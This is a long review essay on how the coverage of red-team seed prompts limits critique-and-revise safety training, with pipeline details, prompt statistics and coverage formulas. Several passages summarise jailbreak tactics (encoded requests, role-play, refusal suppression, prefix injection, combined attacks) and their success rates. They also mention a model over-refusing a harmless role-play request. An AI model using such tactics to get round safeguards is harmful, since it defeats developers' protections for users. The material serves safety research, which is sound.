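# How far the choice of red-team prompts limits what critique-and-revise training can fix

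## Critique-and-revise training and its prompts

Critique-and-revise training is a method for making a language model less harmful using its own corrections. Developers give the model prompts that tend to provoke bad answers, instruct it to criticise each answer against written rules and then rewrite it, and train a model on the rewrites. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the method in December 2022 as Constitutional AI. Google and several smaller groups have since adapted it.

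In critique-and-revise training, the prompts deserve at least as much attention as the rules, because they determine which mistakes the model practises correcting. A rule against helping with fraud has no effect in training until some prompt leads the model to help with fraud. The model may also improve in situations that no prompt raised, which researchers call generalisation. If it generalises widely, a modest set of prompts could fix most of what is wrong with it, but if it generalises narrowly, every gap in the prompts leaves some behaviour uncorrected, however good the rules are.

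### The 2022 pipeline, step by step

In 2022 developers mostly made chatbots safer with human feedback. Crowdworkers compared pairs of answers, a second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward for further training. This took tens of thousands of human labels. It had also made Anthropic's earlier assistant evasive. Once a user raised something objectionable, the assistant could keep giving canned refusals for the rest of the conversation, because crowdworkers had rewarded them. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a model to explain its objections, and to do so without any human labels for harm. Human guidance about harm would consist of a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution, and a few worked examples.

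The pipeline starts from a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not trained to decline harmful ones. Such models have legitimate uses elsewhere, and *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* gives the example of testing for dangerous capabilities in biosecurity, where an ordinary chatbot would often refuse the test questions. Here the model has to produce harmful responses, because a refusal would leave nothing to correct.

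A seed prompt is a prompt used to provoke the behaviour that the pipeline is meant to correct. In Bai and colleagues' example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the helpful-only model recommends a fictitious app for doing so. The pipeline then adds a pre-written instruction to identify ways the answer is harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. The model replies that breaking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. The pipeline adds a matching instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the model's new answer advises strongly against the idea and warns of legal trouble.

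Finally, the pipeline joins the user's original question to the new answer and discards the bad answer and the critique. The result looks like an ordinary exchange between a user and a well-behaved assistant. It has the same format as the input, so it can be critiqued and revised again. In the 2022 work, every prompt went through the pipeline four times.

In each round, the pipeline draws one principle at random from a list of 16. A principle in this stage is a pair of instructions, one for the critique and one for the rewrite. Many are near-duplicates about harm in general. Others are narrower, covering misogyny, help with crime, whether the answer suits young children, or whether it resembles what a sensitive friend or therapist would say. The draw ignores the subject of the prompt, so the principle can be unrelated to the question. In one example of this from the paper's appendix, the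 user asks about shoplifting, and the first rewrite already advises against theft and suggests food banks. The second critique finds nothing wrong. By the fourth, the model writes that frank talk about illegality may be too intense for young children, and the last rewrite drops the point about the law. Bai and colleagues found that the first rewrite usually removed most of the harm and that later ones changed little. They also had to show the model sample critiques and rewrites, because it sometimes wrote a critique when a rewrite was due.

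The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Bai and colleagues took a pretrained model, which had so far only learned to continue text, and trained it on the rewrites from all four rounds. They mixed in ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, both answers and a principle from a second list of 16, such as one that favours what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities it assigns to the two answers become a label. A preference model learns from these labels and from human labels for helpfulness, and its scores serve as the reward. This stage involves no critique or revision, so strictly speaking critique-and-revise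 training is only the supervised half of Constitutional AI. The seed prompts matter in both halves, because the model can earn a reward for harmlessness only on the prompts it is given.

### How many prompts, and whose

Bai and colleagues call their seed prompts red-team prompts, after the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. Crowdworkers wrote some of them while trying to bait a model in conversation. A pretrained model generated the rest from a few examples.

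| Stage | Red-team prompts by people | Red-team prompts by a model | Prompts for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique, rewriting and fine-tuning | 42,496 | 140,335 | 135,296 |
| Reinforcement learning | the same 42,496 | the same 140,335, plus 491,142 more | the same 135,296, plus 474,300 more |

People wrote 23% of the red-team prompts in the first stage and about 6% in the second. The first stage had 182,831 red-team prompts, each with four rewritten answers, for a total of roughly 731,000 corrected answers. That total overstates the variety of the training, because the model saw four corrections of each situation. The generated prompts may also be of only a few kinds, since a model wrote them by continuing from a few examples.

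### What the experiments varied

To test the results, crowdworkers held conversations in which they chose the better of two models' answers at each turn. Bai and colleagues collected 8,135 such comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness, and converted them into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The fine-tuned model was less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than a model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. After reinforcement learning, the constitutional model was less harmful than both. It was also almost never evasive, although with too much training it became preachy and added the same comforting phrases to most of its answers to red-team prompts.

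Bai and colleagues then changed the pipeline one part at a time. More rounds of rewriting raised the harmlessness scores that a preference model gave to the rewrites, though they warned that high scores are less reliable. Asking for a rewrite without a critique first hurt small models and made hardly any difference to large ones. Adding principles to the constitution had no significant effect on the harmlessness of the rewrites. They expected a longer list to make the answers more varied, which would help the later reinforcement learning, but they did not measure that.

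The flat result for principles cannot show that the prompts were the bottleneck. Many of the principles repeated one another, so a longer list may have added little that was new.

The researchers never varied the prompts, and used the same collection for every reinforcement-learning run so that their other comparisons would be fair. They tested the models on crowdworkers' conversations that were, in the paper's words, "similar in distribution to, but distinct from" the training data, and on 64 hand-picked red-team prompts kept out of training. Held-out tests like these can catch a model that has merely memorised its training data. But if crowdworkers wrote both the training prompts and the test conversations, then both lack whatever did not occur to crowdworkers. The paper shows that the method works on new examples of familiar problems, but not what would have happened with a narrower or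 broader collection of prompts.

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, came a little closer to the question with a replication on Llama 3-8B, a small open model from Meta. Zhang trained it on about 10,000 conversations built from Anthropic's red-team data, added a preference stage with 5,000 more examples, and tested it on HEx-PHI, a red-team set from a different source. The attack success rate, the percentage of attacks that draw a harmful response, fell from 71% to 42%, so the correction carried over partly to the new prompts. One training run on one collection can't show how much of the remaining failure comes from gaps in the seed prompts, particularly as the model had other problems. Many of the rewrites ended in strings of emojis, and the trained model learned to do the same and repeated its closing pleasantries over and over.

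Even when a seed prompt draws out a harmful answer, the model may fail to correct it. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (Chacón Menke and Phan, 2025) tested critique and revision, without any subsequent training, on four small models whose tendency to refuse had first been suppressed. The test used 90 harmful prompts from six categories. Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to notice that their own answers were harmful, and some critiques even suggested ways to improve the harmful answer. Llama 3.1 tended to spot the problem but keep the dangerous content and add a warning. Training on rewrites like these would teach a model to keep producing harmful content on the topics the prompts covered.

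Larger models do better, though not perfectly. In *Statutory AI*, Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) put 1,000 adversarial prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and, with GPT-5 as the judge, found 62.3% of the first answers harmful. Four rounds of Anthropic's critique-and-revise loop, again with no training, reduced that to 14.5%. A variant that first sorts each prompt into one of five legal themes, then criticises the answer against the relevant articles of the French penal code, reached 3.6% in a single round. The two procedures differ in several ways, so the better match between rule and prompt does not account for all of the improvement, but the method can clearly do better than drawing rules at random from a general list. However, the variant has no articles for prompts outside the five themes, and Delage and colleagues left such prompts out of the test.

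This makes it harder to tell why harmful behaviour remains after training. The seed prompts may have missed the situation in which it occurs, or they may have included it but the critique or the rewrite went wrong.

### The method in current use

Few developers now run the 2022 recipe unchanged. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), a research paper, comes closest. It has a model criticise an answer under one principle and revise it, then fine-tunes a Mistral model on the original prompts with the revised answers.

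In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long constitution that explains the company's reasons. Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including conversations to which it might be relevant, answers in line with it, and rankings of possible answers. The model therefore writes some of the situations as well as the corrections. Fortune (2026) described the training as having the AI critique and revise its own responses. Anthropic's announcement does not mention that loop, but *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic pipeline in which Claude rewrites draft answers with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Anthropic still names the constitution's values as the goal of post-training for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026.

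According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's developers collect adversarial prompts and look for answers that either break a safety policy or refuse unnecessarily. They revise those answers with a mixture of human work and automated recipes "loosely inspired by Constitutional AI". They aim for prompts that cover the safety policies across common uses of the model.

Reflection, which released its open-weight model Beam in November 2026, uses a more distantly related method. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one model that reads the safety policy and writes several candidate answers with their reasoning, a judge that discards the bad ones, and another model that rewrites the remaining reasoning so that it no longer recites the policy. No step critiques a harmful first draft, so results from such a system apply to critique-and-revise training only by analogy, as does much of the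 evidence on prompt collections.

### People, models and search

Seed prompts come either from people, such as the crowdworkers in 2022, or from models, which imitate examples or work from a description of what the developers want. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a description. Claude Opus 4.8 reads a constitution and generates questions to which one of its rules applies. This ties the prompts firmly to the rules, and probably also to what the people who wrote the rules foresaw.

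The third source is search, in which someone tries prompts against a particular model and uses the results to decide what to try next. In Google's version, attacker models converse with Gemini, judge models score the conversations, and the attackers use the scores as a reward. *Gemini 2.5* reports that this produces thousands of informative examples per hour for each area. Reflection's developers used a longer loop. In each round, they trained a model, generated prompts to draw harmful answers or needless refusals from it, and added the successful prompts to the data for the next round.

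A language model can write the prompts in both search and plain generation, but in a search the target's answers affect which prompts come next. This matters more as models improve, because prompts become outdated. When Delage and colleagues tried two well-known older collections on Gemini 2.5 Flash by hand, they found no harmful answers. The prompts were too explicit, and the model recognised and refused them. A different adversarial collection drew harmful answers from the same model on 58 of 100 trial prompts. Starting from a helpful-only model avoids refusals during training, but it does not make an old collection resemble the attacks used against current models.

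### Four dimensions of coverage

Coverage is the share of situations arising in use that a prompt collection represents. No one can calculate it exactly, because no one has a full list of those situations, but one can still ask how a collection is narrow. Four kinds of narrowness account for most of the differences between collections.

A prompt's topic is the harmful subject it concerns, such as fraud, self-harm or weapons. Topic is the easiest dimension to plan for, because a developer's safety policy already lists harm areas. Beam's safety data, for example, includes every harm area in Reflection's policy.

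A tactic is the way someone words or frames a request. A user can ask for the same forbidden thing outright, wrap it in a story, encode it or hide it among innocent questions. A collection of prompts can cover every topic and still contain almost nothing but blunt requests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* treats jailbreaks, which are tactics for getting around a model's safety training, as a separate category, with examples from human testers and automated systems.

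Format includes the language, the length of the conversation and the presence of tools. The 2022 prompts were partial text conversations, often with several turns and without tools. Format can matter even when the policy stays the same. Compared with the older Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke Google's content policies less often in English text (down 8.2%), slightly more often in other languages (up 1.1%) and more often in response to images (up 6.4%). Google's reviewers found nothing egregious in the increases, and *Gemini 2.5* does not trace them to the training prompts. Still, an average over formats can hide an increase in violations in some formats when violations fall in others.

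The fourth dimension is who initiates the harm. In nearly all red-teaming, the user asks for something harmful and the model is supposed to decline. But a model can also cause harm on its own initiative while working on a legitimate task, especially when it is an agent, a model that takes actions through tools such as email, files or code. A seed prompt for that case needs a task, a means of doing damage and a reason for the model to be tempted, but it need not contain a harmful request. Prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that an agent reads, is closer to the user-initiated case because someone outside the model still wants the harm done.

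A collection of red-team prompts can include every topic, tactic, format and initiator on its lists and still miss most combinations of them. Ten topics, ten tactics, five formats and two possible initiators already make 1,000 combinations. Even Beam's deliberately mixed set for reinforcement learning consists mostly of single-turn tasks. Kutasov and colleagues report that when Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its training environments for harmlessness were chats without tools. Their baseline environments ranged widely in topic, but most put a harmful request or a jailbreak attempt in the user's message.

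## Theoretical arguments for a limit

Critique-and-revise training corrects a harmful behaviour only if four steps succeed in order. A seed prompt must elicit the behaviour, the model must identify what is wrong when it critiques its own response, and its revision must remove the harm. Training on the revision must then make the improvement last and, preferably, generalise to situations that no seed prompt covered.

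Each step works only on what the previous one passes on, so the success rates multiply. In a hypothetical case where the seed prompts draw out 90% of a model's failures in some area, and recognition, repair and retention each succeed 90% of the time, training corrects about 66% of the failures. Perfect prompts would raise that to 73%. But if the prompts draw out only 10% of the failures, even a flawless critic can't raise the total above 10% unless the correction generalizes to failures the prompts missed.

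### Bad prompts or a bad critic

A developer who keeps the training records can usually tell which step went wrong. If no seed prompt ever produced the behaviour, the problem is in the prompts. If the records contain harmful answers with rewrites that are still harmful, more prompts of the same kind won't help and may do harm, because the model trains on the bad rewrites. The small models that Chacón Menke and Phan tested failed in the second way.

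The critic's rules also affect what the training can fix. Delage and colleagues' variant, which matched each prompt to relevant law, left fewer harmful answers than Anthropic's general loop did on the same prompts, so the prompts can't explain the difference. A critic whose rules cover only crime and toxicity may also fail to flag an agent's careless deletion of a user's files.

A critic also has to understand what it is reading. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) point out in *Jailbroken* that a weaker model used as a filter cannot flag a request written in an encoding it cannot decode. The same applies to critics. Using one model as both author and critic avoids this mismatch in ability but gives both roles the same blind spots.

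### Prompts the model already handles

A seed prompt on the right subject teaches the model very little if the model already answers it well. The critique contains no objections, and the revision largely repeats the first answer. Fine-tuning then raises the probability of words the model would have written anyway. In the standard method, the push towards each word in the revision is proportional to one minus the probability the model already gives it, so a word at 10% gets 90 times the push of a word at 99%.

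Much the same happens in reinforcement learning. If both of the model's answers to a prompt are harmless, the feedback model has no basis for ranking them by harm, so its choice probably depends on style.

The number of prompts in a collection can be a misleading measure of how much the pipeline has to correct. If a model fails on 2% of 10,000 prompts, the pipeline has about 200 failures to correct. The older collections that drew no harmful answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash would have supplied none. Starting from a helpful-only model yields more failures from the same prompts. Training on easy prompts doesn't teach a model to repair failures, but it can help keep the model from losing good habits or refusing harmless requests. In the 2022 pipeline, it also taught a raw pretrained model to answer like an assistant.

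### How much failure remains

Suppose we divide everything people do with a model into regions, such as English chat or work with tools. Each region has a share of use, q, and a failure rate before training, f. Training corrects some fraction of the failures there, g. The residual failure, meaning the harmful behaviour that remains after training, is the sum over all regions:

residual failure = Σ q × f × (1 − g)

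Without any spread, g is zero wherever there are no seed prompts. Improving the critic, the rules or the existing prompts then cannot reduce the failures in those regions, so those failures set a minimum for the total.

The table works through an invented example with three regions. Each entry in the last three columns is a region's contribution to total failure.

| Region | Share of use (q) | Failure rate (f) | Before training | After correcting 95% of chat failures | The same, with 50% spread elsewhere |
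|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80% | 10% | 8.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Other languages | 15% | 20% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Tool use | 5% | 40% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 13.0% | 5.4% | 2.9% |

Training on chat prompts alone cuts the total failure rate by more than half, from 13% to 5.4%. Correcting every remaining chat failure would only bring it down to 5%, so even another 100,000 chat prompts could lower it by at most 0.4 percentage points.

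Now suppose chat falls to 55% of use, tool use rises to 30%, and other languages stay at 15%. The same trained model now fails 15.3% of the time, which is worse than the 13% before training. Tool use accounts for 12 of the 15.3 points.

The floor on total failure is lower if chat training also corrects failures outside chat. If it corrects half of the failures in both other languages and tool use, total failure is 2.9% under the original pattern of use and 7.8% under the new one. But failure after the shift also depends on where the correction spreads. If chat training corrects 80% of failures in other languages and none in tool use, total failure under the original pattern is 3.0%, so a developer could hardly tell this model from the one with even spread. After the shift, this model fails 12.9% of the time, compared with 7.8% for the other.

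Patterns of use change over time. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) tracked misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic across several OpenAI models. For the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI was also adjusting its system prompts in that period, so changes in use explain only part of this variation.

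The formula counts every failure equally, whether it is a rude reply or a deleted database. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) splits a classifier's accuracy between well-supported and poorly supported situations in much the same way, but adds a weight for how serious each situation is. The fraction g can be negative if training on bad rewrites makes a region worse.

The biggest simplification is the assumption of no spread, which taken literally means that training on one wording of a question has no effect on any other wording. No language model behaves that way. Zhang's replication, for example, also made the model safer on prompts from a different source. The strict floor is therefore a limiting case. The real disagreement is about how quickly g falls as situations get further from the seed prompts, and only experiments can settle that.

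### Estimating what a sample has missed

To use the formula, a developer has to list the regions, but attackers come up with tactics that nobody has listed. The Good–Turing method estimates how much a sample has missed by dividing the number of types that appear exactly once by the size of the sample. Each of those types was new when it appeared, so if a sample contains many of them, further sampling will probably turn up more new types.

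For example, if red-teamers collect 1,000 successful attacks, sort them by tactic, and find that 40 tactics appear only once, the estimated chance that the next successful attack uses an unseen tactic is 40 in 1,000, or 4%. Because this is a share of attacks rather than of tactics, that 4% could include thousands of rare tactics.

The estimate is also rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies the method to facts in training data, restates a standard bound on its error. At 95% confidence, the true figure is within about 16 percentage points of the estimate for a sample of 1,000, and within 1.6 points for a sample of 100,000. So if 1,000 attacks give an estimate of 4%, the true figure could still be nearly 20%.

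The result also depends on what counts as a type. More tactics will look new if red-teamers treat each variation of a role-play attack as a separate type than if they group all role-play attacks together. Pal and colleagues saw this effect in motion-sensor data. When they divided 14 activities into 78 finer states, the share of situations with too few examples rose, though the data were the same.

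A developer who keeps testing until the estimated chance of a new kind of failure looks low enough may stop because of a lucky result. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) devised a bound on this chance that remains valid however often the developer checks it. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 categories. At the start, the chance that the next session would contain a new kind of failure was around 15%. Their method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that this chance had fallen below 10%.

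The calculation is simpler when a test finds no failures. If a model fails on a fraction p of prompts, the chance that it passes n independent prompts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n prompts without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this rule of three to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Passing 3,000 prompts puts the failure rate below 0.1%, which still allows up to 1,000 failures a day in a service with a million conversations a day. A perfect score on 64 prompts, the number Bai and colleagues picked by hand for their held-out test, would only put it below 4.7%.

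Both calculations hold only for the source the sample came from. In the invented example above, a model with perfectly corrected chat would pass 3,000 chat prompts without a failure. The rule of three would correctly put its failure rate in chat below 0.1%, but its overall failure rate would be 5%.

The prompts also have to be independent. If a prompt generator keeps repeating a few successful patterns (mode collapse), 3,000 of its prompts may amount to only a few dozen independent tests. Attackers also don't pick prompts at random. A failure that ordinary users would hit once in 10,000 conversations may come up at every attempt once someone has found it and posted it online. Li and colleagues' method can adjust for testing on a different mix of tasks from the one in use, but only if the ratio between the two mixes is known and bounded, and nobody knows that ratio for future attacks.

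OpenAI samples from real use. Williams and colleagues take conversations with an older model, have a new model write the next reply, and look for misbehaviour in the results. They think coverage then depends mostly on having enough conversations and an auditor good enough to notice what is in them. With about 700,000 conversations, they could expect to catch any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred in at least 0.00286% of cases, or one in 35,000. This threshold is higher than the rule of three would give for the same sample, about one in 233,000, because they required ten sightings of a behaviour and allowed for up to ten new kinds. They also assumed that the auditor would notice anything that appeared ten times. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects when a drug trial reports none.

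Williams and colleagues tried to predict whether various kinds of prohibited content would become more or less common with each new model, using either ordinary traffic or a set of older conversations chosen because they had provoked misbehaviour. In the 13 cases where the rate went on to change by at least half, ordinary traffic gave the right direction 12 times and the difficult set 7 times. The sample of ordinary traffic left out business accounts, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files, so the results don't carry over to those.

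### A bound for new domains

Learning theory has a more general result about training in one place and working in another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that sort inputs into two groups, such as a spam filter trained on one person's email and used on another's. They call the training situation the source domain and the new situation the target domain. For any classifier h, leaving aside a term for sampling error,

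target error ≤ source error + ½ d + λ

The source error is how often h is wrong in the training domain. The divergence, d, measures how much the two domains differ for the family of classifiers that h belongs to. Any two classifiers in the family may disagree more often in one domain than in the other. The largest such difference in disagreement rates, doubled, is d, so half of d is between 0 and 1. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error across both domains that any single classifier in the family achieves. If λ is large, no classifier in the family does well in both domains, so training on the source alone can't be expected to produce one that does.

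For critique-and-revise training, the source is the collection of seed prompts, the target is actual use, and the closest thing to a classifier is the model's decision whether to comply or decline. Suppose the model gets 1% of these decisions wrong on the seed prompts, half the divergence is 0.30, and λ is 0.02. Its error in actual use is then at most 33%, though it could still be 1%. Because the bound gives only an upper limit on error, it can't be used to prove that a narrow collection leaves failures behind, but it does show why good results on the seed prompts guarantee so little in actual use.

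The bound is hard to compute for a language model. The theorem covers yes-or-no decisions, but a language model writes open-ended text, and its answers can be partly harmful or harmful only in context. The sampling term also depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is. With a VC dimension of just 1,000 and a million unlabelled examples from each domain, that term alone is about 0.68. A model with billions of parameters would almost certainly have a far higher VC dimension, which would push the bound past 100% and make it useless.

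A more flexible family of classifiers also increases the divergence. A large model can easily tell a chat from a log of tool calls. If its family of classifiers can separate the two perfectly, half the divergence is 1, and the bound again allows an error of 100%. The same model might still successfully apply what it learned in chat to tool use, but the theorem cannot take that into account.

Finally, calculating the bound requires examples from the target domain, and future attacks don't exist yet. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating λ usually takes labelled target examples. A large λ can prevent successful transfer even when the divergence is zero. The bound is therefore useful as a list of what can go wrong, but it doesn't give a number for any real model.

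### Abilities that outrun safety training

Wei and colleagues proposed mismatched generalisation, a problem of coverage, as one explanation for why safety-trained models can still be jailbroken. Pretraining text is far more varied than safety training data, so a model learns abilities, such as reading encoded text or following odd formats, that safety training does not cover. Given a harmful request in such a form, the model can still follow the instruction but may not detect a reason to refuse. In the formula, this region has a high f and a g close to zero.

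They tested the idea in 2023 on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming. When asked plainly, GPT-4 complied with 3% of the requests and Claude with none. When they encoded the requests and asked for encoded answers, GPT-4 complied with 34% and Claude with 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, mostly because it couldn't make sense of the encoding. The stronger models were more vulnerable because they could understand it. The developers had already covered the topics of these requests, but the encoded form was new.

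Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role-play, and every role-play attack in the study failed on it. For each of the 32 requests, however, at least one of the other attacks succeeded. The model also refused a harmless request framed as the same role-play. The correction had spread to harmless uses of the same tactic but not to harmful uses of different ones.

The most effective combination of tactics succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4, far more than any of its main tactics did alone. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on this result, hypothesizing that a model can withstand several tactics one at a time and still fail when an attacker combines them. Possible combinations quickly outnumber the tactics themselves, since ten tactics make 45 pairs and 120 triples.

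Wei and colleagues concluded that more data and larger models alone would not solve the problem, since each new ability adds to what safety training must cover. Their argument is plausible but not conclusive, because they couldn't see the training data and had to infer what it lacked from how the models behaved. The models had also been trained with their makers' own mixtures of methods, not with critique-and-revise alone. A stronger model might also form a more general idea of a harmful request and recognise one in any encoding, in which case its safety training would generalise more widely as its abilities grew.

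Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, isolated the effect of form more carefully by writing attacks that had the same meaning but differed in the number of turns, the number of images, or whether they were translated. The structure changed how safely the models behaved. Their proposed defence rewrites the user's input into a form that is easier to check, and improved refusals of harmful inputs without causing more refusals of harmless ones. It makes unusual inputs more like those that training already covers, rather than extending training to the unusual inputs.

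### When training goals conflict

The other explanation in *Jailbroken* is competing objectives, which better coverage would not remove. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. An attacker can write a prompt that the model can refuse only by breaking an instruction or producing unlikely text. GPT-4 complied with 22% of the harmful requests when an attack told it to begin its answer with words that rarely lead into a refusal, and with 6% when told to begin with a neutral greeting. Another attack set rules against the usual language of refusals and succeeded on 25% of the requests. When the researchers reversed those rules, it succeeded on none.

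Developers can include conflicts like these in the seed prompts, and the model will probably handle those particular conflicts better. But many other training examples reward it for following instructions, including the ordinary helpful answers that Bai and colleagues mixed in. Safety and instruction-following therefore still conflict, so g can stay below 1 even in a region with many seed prompts. Training harder for safety risks more over-refusal, as with Claude and role-play.

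The usual reinforcement learning objective rewards good answers but subtracts a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the model as it was before this stage, so the two terms can conflict. At the optimum, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(reward/β). This factor can make a harmful answer rare, but never impossible. Suppose the old model gives a harmful answer 90% of the time, and the safe answer's reward is 5β higher. The new model still gives the harmful answer about 5.7% of the time, even on a prompt that was in the training set.

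In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) base a theorem about jailbreaks on this leftover probability. They divide a prompt into a concept, which is what it is about, and a query, which is how it is worded. This is close to the division between topic and tactic. An attacker may change the query but not the concept. A jailbreak counts as successful if the total probability of harmful answers reaches some small threshold, because an attacker can repeat the prompt until a harmful one appears.

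Their result needs three main assumptions. The concept alone determines which answers are possible, and the query only changes how likely each one is. After safety training, the model still gives mostly meaningful answers, and harmful ones remain among the possibilities. Finally, by rewording the query, the attacker can shift the model's probabilities towards harm by up to a distance ε. The chance that a jailbreak exists is then at least

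1 − γ × (1 − Φ)

Here Φ is between 0 and 1 and grows with ε and with the number of harmful answers relative to safe ones. The quantity γ measures how much training has concentrated the model's likely behaviour in the safe region the attacker can't reach, relative to an even spread. With Φ at 0.98, the chance is at least 98% if γ is 1 and at least 80% if γ is 10. If γ is 50, the guaranteed minimum is zero, so the theorem gives no useful bound.

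Su and colleagues prove less than their paper's title suggests. Their theorem shows that jailbreaks are very likely if training has not made the model extremely safe and the attacker is already assumed to be strong. It doesn't estimate ε for any real attacker or γ for any real model. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that harmful answers remain possible, although Su and colleagues cite experiments that extracted such answers from safety-trained models just by changing how the software picks words. They acknowledge that the framework may not fully account for conversations with several turns. The seed prompts don't appear in the theorem. If its assumptions hold, covering every topic with them would not be enough to prevent jailbreaks.

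Su and colleagues also tested a remedy that doesn't change the training prompts. For harmful prompts, they changed the penalty to keep the new model's answers close to those the old model gives when it is first reminded of ethical standards. They trained one model with the usual penalty and one with theirs on the same public dataset, using a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, without critique or rewriting. The change lowered the average attack success rate from 42% to 37% on one standard set of attacks and from 28% to 21% on another, with a slight loss of helpfulness. Since both runs used the same prompts, some of the failure left by the usual training came from its objective.

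## Surveys of human-written and model-generated prompts

Training fixes no failures in a region without seed prompts unless correction spreads there from elsewhere, so it matters which regions real collections leave out. Developers rarely publish their seed prompts, so most of the evidence comes from collections that researchers have released and from a few tables in companies' papers. This evidence is about the prompts and their writers, and none of it involves training except some fine-tuning experiments covered at the end.

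### The crowdworkers of 2022

In 2022 Anthropic had crowdworkers attack its chatbots, which produced one of the best-documented collections of red-team prompts and the one closest to critique-and-revise training. Bai and colleagues took their 42,496 human-written red-team prompts from this work. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 of the attacks and described how the workers produced them in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*.

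The 324 workers all lived in the United States. Most came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic paid $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. Workers could finish at least two sets an hour, so they could earn at least $15 an hour, California's minimum wage. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, only two were 65 or older, and about two-thirds had a college degree, compared with a third of the US population.

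Anthropic told workers to make the assistant behave badly and "to get it to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". It gave a few example topics but let workers choose their own. Workers had to stick to one topic per conversation and avoid obvious profanity, and Anthropic encouraged them to choose topics within their own tolerance for disturbing material. Most conversations lasted one to four turns.

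Roughly 50 people produced about 80% of the attacks, or around 620 each. Paying by the set also rewarded speed. Some workers wrote a fill-in-the-blank request for insults and submitted it repeatedly with different words in the blanks. The collection therefore contains far fewer independent ideas than attacks.

Reviewers later gave each of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks up to two of 20 topic tags. The five most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying. Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation, terrorism and animal abuse were less common. This mix is consistent with the workers' instructions, which asked for offensive speech and let them avoid upsetting subjects. But every worker had the same instructions, so the data can't be used to tell whether the wording caused the mix.

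Ganguli and colleagues also mapped the whole collection, placing similar conversations close together. They found some groups they hadn't expected, including a small one of subtle attempts to obtain misinformation. Another 916 attacks sought personal information such as addresses.

The researchers saw no attacks that asked for harmful code, although the models had trained partly on Python code. The released data, which held tens of thousands of attempts by outsiders, also lacked role-play attacks, in which a user asks the model to speak as a malevolent character. A few of Anthropic's own staff had found that these attacks worked when they tried out the models informally.

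### What the instructions ask for

Later exercises have mostly been less open-ended. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 exercises with human attackers and 190 automated methods. Among the human exercises whose target they recorded, 21 named specific categories of harm and five left the choice open. Naming categories makes it more likely that someone will look for a rare harm, but the organisers' list then largely determines the topics.

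Instructions can restrict tactics and formats too. In a 2021 Meta exercise, the instructions defined the target as hate speech, personal attacks and profanity, and limited each message to 30 words, too few to build an elaborate fictional scenario. A more recent exercise at the Korean university KAIST recruited people with personal experience of stereotypes in Korea, gave them cards suggesting strategies, and paid them $38. Gray Swan, an AI security company, recruited cybersecurity professionals and forbade destructive actions. Both of these later exercises brought in knowledge that the 2022 crowdworkers may have lacked, but Feffer and colleagues describe only how the organisers ran them and not the mix of prompts that resulted.

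They then tested how instructions affect a simulated attacker. They took the real instructions from five exercises, including Anthropic's from 2022 and the three above, and had a language model rewrite each one to target physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy. Each rewrite named the harm at one of three levels of detail: the broad area, a narrower area within it, or one specific harm. For each of the resulting 45 sets of instructions, the same attacker model wrote 100 prompts and refined them against five open-weight models, for 22,500 attacks. After discarding failed runs, the researchers had another model judge the remaining 20,812 responses.

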